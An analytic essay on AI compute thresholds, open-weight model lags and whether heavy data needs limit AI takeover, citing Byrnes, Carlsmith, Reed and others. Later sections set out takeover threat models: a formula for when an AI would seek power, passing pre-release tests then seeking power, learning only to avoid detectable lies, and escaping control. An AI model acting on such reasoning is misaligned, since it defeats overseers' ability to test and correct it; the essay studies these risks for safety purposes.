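Some dangerous tools may never need much compute. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised models could help people develop biological weapons.

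### How long a compute threshold lasts

Some laws use training compute to determine which models need the most scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

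Take a capability that costs 10^26 FLOP today. The time it takes to become 10 or 100 times cheaper depends heavily on which estimate of the yearly fall is right:

| Yearly fall in required compute | Years until it costs 10^25 FLOP | Years until it costs 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The last row uses MIRI's best guess for how fast followers catch up. The compute needed to train a model with this capability would fall below California's threshold almost immediately, and below the EU's after nine months to five years.

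A training run would also become affordable to many more people. In a comment on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a reader put the price of 3 × 10^23 FLOP at roughly $200,000. At that price, 10^26 FLOP costs about $67 million and 10^24 costs about $670,000, not counting staff, data or failed experiments. Chips are getting cheaper, and the reader expected the same 3 × 10^23 FLOP to cost about $30,000 in five years.

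So a fixed threshold can keep covering the most capable models even as models below it gain any particular capability. The EU's law lets the European Commission change the threshold and designate a model that falls below it. But if the compute needed for a capability fell 10-fold a year, the threshold would have to fall just as fast to keep covering models with that capability, and the law would soon apply to a very large number of developers.

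### Whether small developers get the same savings

These calculations assume that a new method saves everyone the same proportion of compute. But some methods, such as the transformer, save a larger proportion at larger scale, so a gain measured in the biggest training runs may overstate what a small developer would get.

Suppose a new method gives a 100-fold compute saving in a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and its advantage shrinks as quickly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold cut in compute. A developer with 10^24 FLOP would then get a 17-fold saving, and one with 10^22 would get a 3-fold saving. Matching an old model that used 10^26 FLOP would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, instead of the 10^24 needed if the saving stayed at 100-fold. If requirements fell threefold a year, the developer with 10^24 FLOP would match the old model a little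 over a year later than if the saving had stayed constant.

Small developers also lack the leaders' unpublished methods and expensive training data. Distillation gets around much of this, because a student model benefits from its teacher's scale, methods and data. But it only works if the developer can get enough of the teacher's answers.

A group may not need to train a model if an existing one is good enough for its purposes. If a developer releases a model's parameters, or weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Pilz and colleagues point out that such a release cannot be undone, and that thieves could steal weights that a developer keeps private.

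### How far open-weight models trail

By late 2026, the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its general capabilities index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated that on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

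The lag is longer on some tests. The best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't easily train for questions they haven't seen, so the private benchmarks may better measure the gap in general ability.

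Even the longer lags leave little time to prepare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 was given security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

Open models have nevertheless not overtaken closed ones. The newsletter Interconnects describes them as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep gaining the ability to do new and more valuable tasks. Pilz and colleagues' account predicts this. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may also be staying ahead by using feedback from their many customers for reinforcement learning.

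These lags don't show that a small group could train such a model. Companies chose to release the open models. If they stopped, the slower fall in training costs would matter much more. Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in 2026 but decided against it.

### "Brain in a box in a basement"

Byrnes expects dangerous AI to arrive much more suddenly. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a small group with few resources could build superintelligence (an AI far better than people at working things out in almost every field) with almost no warning.

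The argument starts from the belief that scaling up language models will never produce AI of this kind. Byrnes expects the cortex's better learning algorithm to be fairly simple, since it has to fit in the genome. To explain why nobody has found it yet, Byrnes argues that good ideas sometimes arrive late even when there is money to be made, as with wheels on suitcases.

Language models might discover the new algorithm themselves, in which case the discovery would be part of the gradual automation of research. Byrnes expected them to remain useful tools, like search engines, rather than become researchers. That prediction looks weaker now that Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI development work. But Byrnes is mainly concerned with what happens after the discovery, and the algorithm could be just as dangerous if an AI found it.

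Byrnes also expects the new kind of AI to need little training data. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, whereas this AI would work things out from its own experience, much as AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes notes that children without a grammatical language have invented one, as with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A group that had the algorithm for this AI wouldn't need trillions of tokens or thousands of expert demonstrations to train it.

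One premise is Byrnes's guess that a single consumer graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so this would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and cost about $13,000 at the price given above.

This guess rests mainly on an estimate of how much computation the brain does. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that 10^13 to 10^14 signals cross the brain's synapses each second and counts about one operation for each, which gives at most about 10^14 FLOP per second. By age 12, a child has been awake for roughly 200 million seconds, so at that rate the brain would have done at most about 2 × 10^22 FLOP while awake.

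Byrnes thinks a computer could need even less, because it wouldn't have to simulate neurons in detail. For comparison, the Super Nintendo games console ran at about 3 megahertz, but a perfectly accurate simulation of it needed a computer running at about 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster. Less exact simulations ran well on computers from the 1990s.

A single card working at 10^14 FLOP per second would take over six years to do 2 × 10^22 operations. Byrnes says that training on one card might take many months, but he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are data-centre chips that anyone can rent. Ten H100s running at full speed, about 10^15 FLOP per second each, would do the same number of operations in a little over three weeks.

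The last premise is that progress would be very fast once the new algorithm did anything impressive. Byrnes guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take up to 30 person-years of research, spread over at most about two years. An AI that had reached human level without imitating people wouldn't be limited by what people already know. Its developers could also make it larger, run it faster and copy it. Human researchers could do the little work that remained, so the AI wouldn't have to improve itself, as it would in a software intelligence explosion.

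### Whether a data-efficient AI would need more compute

The evidence on data efficiency gives some reason to doubt that training could take so little compute. Ensembles, and agents that practise inside a learned model of the world, get more from limited data but use much more compute. If an AI that learned from as little data as a child does were a scaled-up version of these methods, training it would probably take a data centre.

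But this trade-off doesn't always hold. The transformer probably saved both text and compute compared with the LSTM, and contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun also reduced both. Byrnes replies that a new algorithm could have a completely different relationship between compute and performance, so we can learn little about it from the trade-offs in today's methods.

So a lot depends on whether the estimate of 10^14 FLOP per second is right, and others expect AI to need far more. When Byrnes wrote in 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second five years after someone first demonstrated it. At that speed, the same 200 million seconds of learning would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. Byrnes thinks the forecasters may have assumed that nobody would find much better algorithms. But I don't think anyone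 understands the brain well enough to rule out either figure.

### Whether the first version would be cheap

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects that even if the finished algorithm needed little compute, early versions would be much less efficient. Greenblatt predicts that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody would use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research. Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new algorithm with language models and human data, which would make the change more gradual.

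Greenblatt points out that a simple idea can still take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers needed many years to work it out. Greenblatt also estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play in Go takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

Byrnes replies that an incomplete version wouldn't be impressive. It might lack parts essential for general intelligence, in which case it would do nothing that language models couldn't already do, and few people would notice it. Byrnes also thinks adding imitation could make the AI worse at learning. Someone who hears a confusing remark can ask what it means, and a habit of repeating the remark would get in the way of understanding it.

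Another commenter argued that evolution improves brains in small steps, so each part of the algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. That suggests researchers would also see gradual improvement. Someone replied that researchers might add the parts in a different order. Inventors developed the steam engine in useful stages, but if a person copied a modern one piece by piece, it might do nothing until the last piece was in place.

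Byrnes sees some support in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a given approach allows, which fits his low estimate of the gains from core algorithms since the transformer. Many of the other improvements came from language models' reliance on data and compute, which he doesn't expect the new AI to share. He doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence.

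How inefficient the first working version is matters a great deal for regulation. If it needed 10 times as much compute as Byrnes expects the finished version to need, training it would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $130,000. If it needed 1,000 times as much, training would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold, and cost about $13 million. I think Greenblatt's account is more likely, because the first version of a new technology is usually inefficient, but we can't tell from the history of one kind of AI how much less efficient the first version would be.

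### What limits on compute could do

If capabilities spread gradually, oversight of the largest training runs is useful because it covers the developers likely to encounter dangerous capabilities first. Governments can require these developers to test their models and share what they find, then use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to build defences. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for instance, screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that knowing how to make a dangerous virus isn't enough to make one.

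Limits on training are much less effective once a developer has released a model's weights. The compute needed to train a model with a given capability might take four years to fall by a factor of 100, but the capability might appear in an open-weight model after only four to seven months. Rules meant to slow its spread would therefore have to cover the release of weights and their protection against theft, as well as training. A coordinated pause in training would become harder to maintain over time, because more developers would be able to train the models it was meant to prevent.

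Limits on running models would mainly restrict how many copies someone could run. A compute-optimal model trained with 10^26 FLOP has about 900 billion parameters, and producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If training took 100 days, the developer could in theory use the same chips to run about 125,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each, while someone with ten H100s could run about 110. Both numbers would be lower in practice because chips also spend time moving data, but the developer could still run over a thousand times as many copies as the person with ten H100s.

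Oversight of large data centres could therefore help prevent mass cyberattacks, or let governments quickly shut down a large group of harmful agents. It would do little to stop a person who needs only one copy of a model for help designing a weapon.

If Byrnes is right, limits on compute would hardly help. Training would use 500 times less compute than the EU's threshold and 5,000 times less than California's. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could do it, and that the research leading up to it would consist of small experiments, which governments are very unlikely to regulate. Limits on running models would fail too, because Byrnes thinks there is a 75% chance that a single 2023 gaming PC could run a human-level AI at human speed. He therefore wants researchers to work out how to make such an AI safe before anyone knows how to build it.

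If Greenblatt is right, the first dangerous versions would need a large cluster, and oversight of data centres could detect them. Governments might then have a year or more to act before the algorithm became cheap enough for almost anyone to use. They would have much less time if its developers published the method or lost control of the weights, since other researchers could start making the algorithm more efficient straight away.

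## Whether heavy data needs limit general capability and takeover

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems would gain power that people never meant to give them, and humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Even if training were cheap, the systems would have to overcome people trying to stop them, often in situations that no training set covers. If AI needs a huge amount of data to learn each new skill, it might not be able to do this.

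### The argument for takeover

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, scientific research or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to work out what they could do with more power.

Such a system might seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Suppose an AI runs an electricity grid, and a flaw in its goals leads it to supply only one of two towns. That is harmful, but engineers can fix it. The AI would be much harder to stop if it also hacked into other computers to improve its planning, or resisted being switched off.

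The full argument has six premises about what happens by 2070. The right-hand column shows where AI's ability to learn in unfamiliar situations matters.

| Premise | Does it depend on learning in unfamiliar situations? |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build such systems | Yes, if developers can't train the powerful skills in advance |
| There are strong incentives to build them | A little, because a fast learner is more useful where training data are scarce |
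| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power than attractive ones that will | Yes, because a system may gain skills or meet situations that nobody tested |
| Some released systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | Yes, for the same reason |
| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Yes, heavily, because people would be fighting back |
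| That would be an existential catastrophe | No |

Carlsmith gave the first four premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, each assuming the earlier ones were true. These multiply to about 14%. The overall estimate was about 5%, which implies a little under 40% for the last two premises together. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

The argument doesn't require superintelligence or a sudden acceleration in AI research. Carlsmith thinks a system that is good only at copying itself and hacking could be very dangerous, and that many systems could together disempower people even if none could do it alone. But he points out that a system that seeks power may not get it. To gain new abilities, a system may need trial and error in the real world, and new technology can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments.

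### The practice-data objection

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, expects AI to take over AI research from end to end, after which the future would be nearly impossible to forecast. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that this would quickly lead to superintelligence, for the following reasons:

1. AI systems become good at what they practise.
2. For most of the world's work, AI companies have nothing for them to practise on.
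3. Better data efficiency can't help where there are no data.
4. Simulations can't supply what is missing.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Reed cites how companies improve their models as evidence that practice matters so much. According to Mechanize, which builds practice environments, one engineer spends about a week on an environment that corrects a single observed failure. Reed thinks that if practice on one task transferred widely to others, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel finds it odd that some people expect a human-like learner soon and are also enthusiastic about training models in one skill at a time, since most of that training would be wasted if such a learner were close.

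The second step depends on the difference between doing a task and describing it. The internet contains a huge amount of code, and a model that learns to predict code is learning to write it. For most other work, the internet has only commentary and advice. A model could predict every word of a politician's biography without learning how to win an election. Reed compares training on this kind of text to training a chess program on articles about chess instead of on games.

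Data efficiency helps only if there is some data to learn from. If a model needs 1,000 examples of a certain kind of negotiation, a hundredfold improvement would let it learn from 10, but no improvement would help if its developer had none.

AI researchers in a data centre could invent practice negotiations, but Reed doubts they could grade them reliably. Even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a test based on problems in real software. Reed also argues that some of the information the AI researchers would need doesn't exist yet, because customers reveal what they want by choosing between real products, and nobody can work out all their preferences beforehand.

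An isolated AI could keep improving on its own tests without getting better at the work they are meant to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Reed describes spending weeks on strategies for Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game, and finding them useless within the first few minutes of play. A superintelligence developed in a data centre might likewise find that its strategies fail when it first tries them in the outside world.

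Patel makes a narrower claim in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He thinks companies can train models on the common parts of office work, but that some jobs, including software engineering, involve problems every day that are far from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. As he understands it, AI companies plan to handle these jobs by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers make models more data-efficient.

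### Bouchard's case that general AI is far off

Yarrow Bouchard (2025) goes further than Reed or Patel. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires fast learning, so a system that has slowly acquired many skills isn't close to it.

The main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the strategy game StarCraft II as well as top players. Bouchard says it practised against itself for 60,000 years of game time. Even a human professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much. The LessWrong post that Byrnes criticised gives 13,300 years, which reduces the ratio to about 580.

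AlphaStar also couldn't adapt. Some top players suspected its results stopped improving because a small group of opponents faced it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses. Bouchard thinks AI would win a best-of-five match but lose a best-of-100 match played over a month. Most human work changes in a similar way, and data about it may be private. For example, there are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions, and important business negotiations happen in private.

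Bouchard doesn't think scale can make up for heavy data needs. One reason is Ord's calculation that expanding reinforcement learning by the same factor again would take five times as much electricity as the world generates in a year. But that calculation assumes today's methods, and the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling several-fold a year.

In 2025 Bouchard put the chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000, and in a later comment put the chance over the next decade at much less than 1 in 10,000. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, another of Bouchard's essays, argues that researchers would first have to solve six problems: planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability.

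If several breakthroughs are needed, that is a good reason to expect delay. But Bouchard also writes that nobody can predict when basic research will succeed, which is hard to reconcile with probabilities so close to zero. Some of the problems also look less serious than they did. For example, Dreamer 4 learned much of how Minecraft works from video with few records of the player's actions, although Minecraft is far simpler than the real world.

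Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that today's methods lack something fundamental, but worries that someone could find it suddenly. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that developers might scale up a working prototype within a year, as they did with reinforcement learning on checkable problems in 2025. We can infer from the gap between people and AI that something is missing, but not how long it will take to find.

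### What slow learners can do when they can check answers

A developer can build a very capable system even if it learns slowly. Patel imagines a person who had to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would hire them, because they would spend most of their life studying. A model can do the reading once and use what it learned in billions of sessions.

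In 2025 Bouchard asked why language models, after writing trillions of tokens, had never produced one correct new idea in any academic field. A year later, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

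OpenAI had already tried a broader approach, giving an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt (*New Math from OpenAI*, Mowshowitz, 2026). The resulting papers solved or made progress on 372 of the problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is about 9% of the problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error.

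Whatever was true when Bouchard wrote, language models have now produced correct new ideas, so a system can evidently do original work without learning as efficiently as a person. But these results are very weak evidence about ability in politics or strategy. In mathematics, a model can fail at nine problems out of ten and lose only compute. It can use a proof checker to find out which attempts worked, and the problem doesn't change in response to those attempts. An AI attempting a takeover would face people who respond, and a single failure might lead them to shut it down. Claude also had help, since according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided its approach until near the end.

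However, some of the skills in Carlsmith's argument are closer to mathematics than to politics. A model can practise hacking on copies of real software and find out immediately whether it got in. Much of AI research also has measurable results. Reed accepts that coding is an exception to the shortage of practice data, and adds that AI companies can test some marketing, communications and legal work within their own businesses.

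A system with only some of these skills might be able to get others indirectly. Carlsmith notes that an AI could steal or earn money and pay people to do what it can't, including people willing to break the law. So the shortage of practice data protects better against an AI that has to win elections than against one that breaks into computers, copies itself and hires help.

### Practice in simulators and after release

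Simulation can replace some real practice. Waymo trains its driving system on billions of simulated miles, using a model that generates what the car's cameras and laser sensors would detect. This works because roads and vehicles behave in fairly regular ways. Waymo can also check the simulator against its cars' real driving. A developer without data from real negotiations has much less to check a simulated negotiation against, so Reed's objection still applies to negotiation.

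A model can also adapt while it works. According to the LessWrong post, language models can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people to learn most levels of ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that models can adapt even without instructions. An agent that can try something and see what happens doesn't need a record of someone else doing the task. This weakens the argument that a model can't learn a task for which no data exist.

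Reed answers that AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell which learning method works best in the real world without a varied set of real problems. They could use thousands of invented games, but games have fixed rules and a clear way to win, and it is unclear whether the ability to learn them carries over to dealing with a government. A reader of Reed's essay suggested that it might carry over suddenly. In some experiments, small networks abruptly begin to generalise after memorising for a long time, but nobody knows whether large models have a similar threshold for broad competence.

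AI models could also learn outside the data centre, from the work that millions of copies already do for people. Patel expects that once models can learn on the job as people do, pooling all the copies' experience could cause what he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", even without further progress in algorithms. Reed would agree that capability can grow this way, but expects it to take years and to be visible to everyone.

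The length of that delay depends partly on how soon models can learn on the job. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn details and preferences at work as well as a person does. In a reply there, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, gives even odds that this will happen by the end of 2028. He expects AI to become better than people at coding first and then to speed up the research that would otherwise take until 2032. Both forecasts date from 2025.

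I think Reed's objection is strong against the idea that an isolated AI could become superhuman at everything within months, but much weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which allows decades and assumes that people will release the systems. Reed's suggestion that policymakers may be paying too much attention to automated research inside AI companies seems premature. Hacking and AI research are among the skills that need the least outside data, so a dangerous system could appear inside a company first.

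### If models learned much faster

Heavy data needs also provide some safety. When a developer has to hire hundreds of experts to teach a model a skill, the developer knows what is being taught and has time to test the result. If models could learn the same skill from a few attempts of their own, they could acquire it after release without anyone planning it.

Suppose an agent needs 10,000 attempts to become good at deceiving security staff and gets ten opportunities a day. Learning the skill would take almost three years, or ten days if the agent became 100 times more data-efficient. Sharing experience would also shorten the time. If 1,000 copies each got ten opportunities a day and pooled everything they learned, they would make 10,000 attempts in one day without any gain in data efficiency.

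New skills can change what a system does even if its goals stay the same. In a later essay, Carlsmith describes the considerations that would make seeking power rational for an AI. One way to write them is

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

where p is the chance of success, A is how much the AI values the power it would gain, I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do, F is how bad failure would be, and S is how much it values carrying on as intended. With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for I, 100 for F and 10 for S, the AI would seek power only if its chance of success were above 61%.

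An AI with a 50% chance would therefore behave well in tests. If it then learned on the job to hack and its chance rose to 70%, the same goals would lead it to seek power. A test before release might have measured its behaviour accurately and still given a false sense of security.

Carlsmith's 2021 report notes that developers can control a system's abilities more easily if its parameters stay fixed. Continual learning would make this control harder. *AI 2027* imagines developers training a model on its recent work every week and eventually every day. Developers would then have to repeat safety tests almost as often to keep them up to date, or limit what the model could learn between tests.

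People might also have less warning. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to make clumsy attempts to lie or escape, and hopes that people would learn from these "warning shots". If systems improved quickly, there would be less time between the first such attempt and one that people couldn't stop. A more capable system would also be better at predicting which attempts people would notice. When developers penalise a model for lying, it may learn not to lie, or it may learn only to avoid lies that they can detect. A faster learner could need fewer penalties for either lesson.

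Gruetzemacher (2026) finds that very little research addresses how to respond once an AI is operating outside human control, and proposes preparing ways to contain such an AI and neutralise the threat. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates on what a system is used for and the environment it runs in, because researchers don't understand AI systems' capabilities and tendencies well enough. Limits on what a system can access would be especially useful if it learns quickly, because developers can set them without knowing what it will learn.

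Better data efficiency could make AI safer in other ways. Carlsmith thinks human feedback will probably be important for giving AI the right goals, but says developers need methods that don't require unrealistic amounts of it. If a model could learn from 1,000 judgements instead of 100,000, experts could spend much longer on each one. Ordinary users might benefit too, because a model that retained what it learned from working with them would follow their wishes better. Patel describes a model that began to make good suggestions for an essay after he had rewritten several of its paragraphs, but forgot his preferences when the session ended.

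A more data-efficient training method would improve safety most where people can recognise good behaviour. It would help less with plans too complicated for people to judge. A few examples can also fit many different goals, and Carlsmith warns that an AI can understand what people want without caring about it. Any safety benefit would therefore depend on how developers used the method. In contrast, a system that kept learning could pick up dangerous skills without anyone intending it.

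The table shows how different trends in efficiency affect the main arguments about risk. "Up" means a trend makes the outcome more likely, and "down" means less likely.

| Trend | Small groups build dangerous AI | AI research accelerates itself | AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed capability takes less compute | Up | Up, if AI researchers can run more useful experiments | Up slightly, because capable systems arrive sooner |
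| New methods save most at large scale | Down, because small groups get less of the saving | Down, if compute stops growing | Little direct effect |
| Training data improve for tasks with checkable answers | Up, through distillation and open weights | Up, because AI can make more of these data | Up for hacking and research, with little effect on political skill |
| Models learn more from the same data by using more compute | Little effect, because small groups lack the compute | Up slightly, if compute is plentiful | Up slightly, where data are scarce |
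| Important skills still need real-world data | Down, for those skills | Down | Down at first, but less so once AI is in wide use |
| Models learn new skills from a few attempts | Up, especially if the method also saves compute | Up | Up, though less so if developers use it to teach human preferences |
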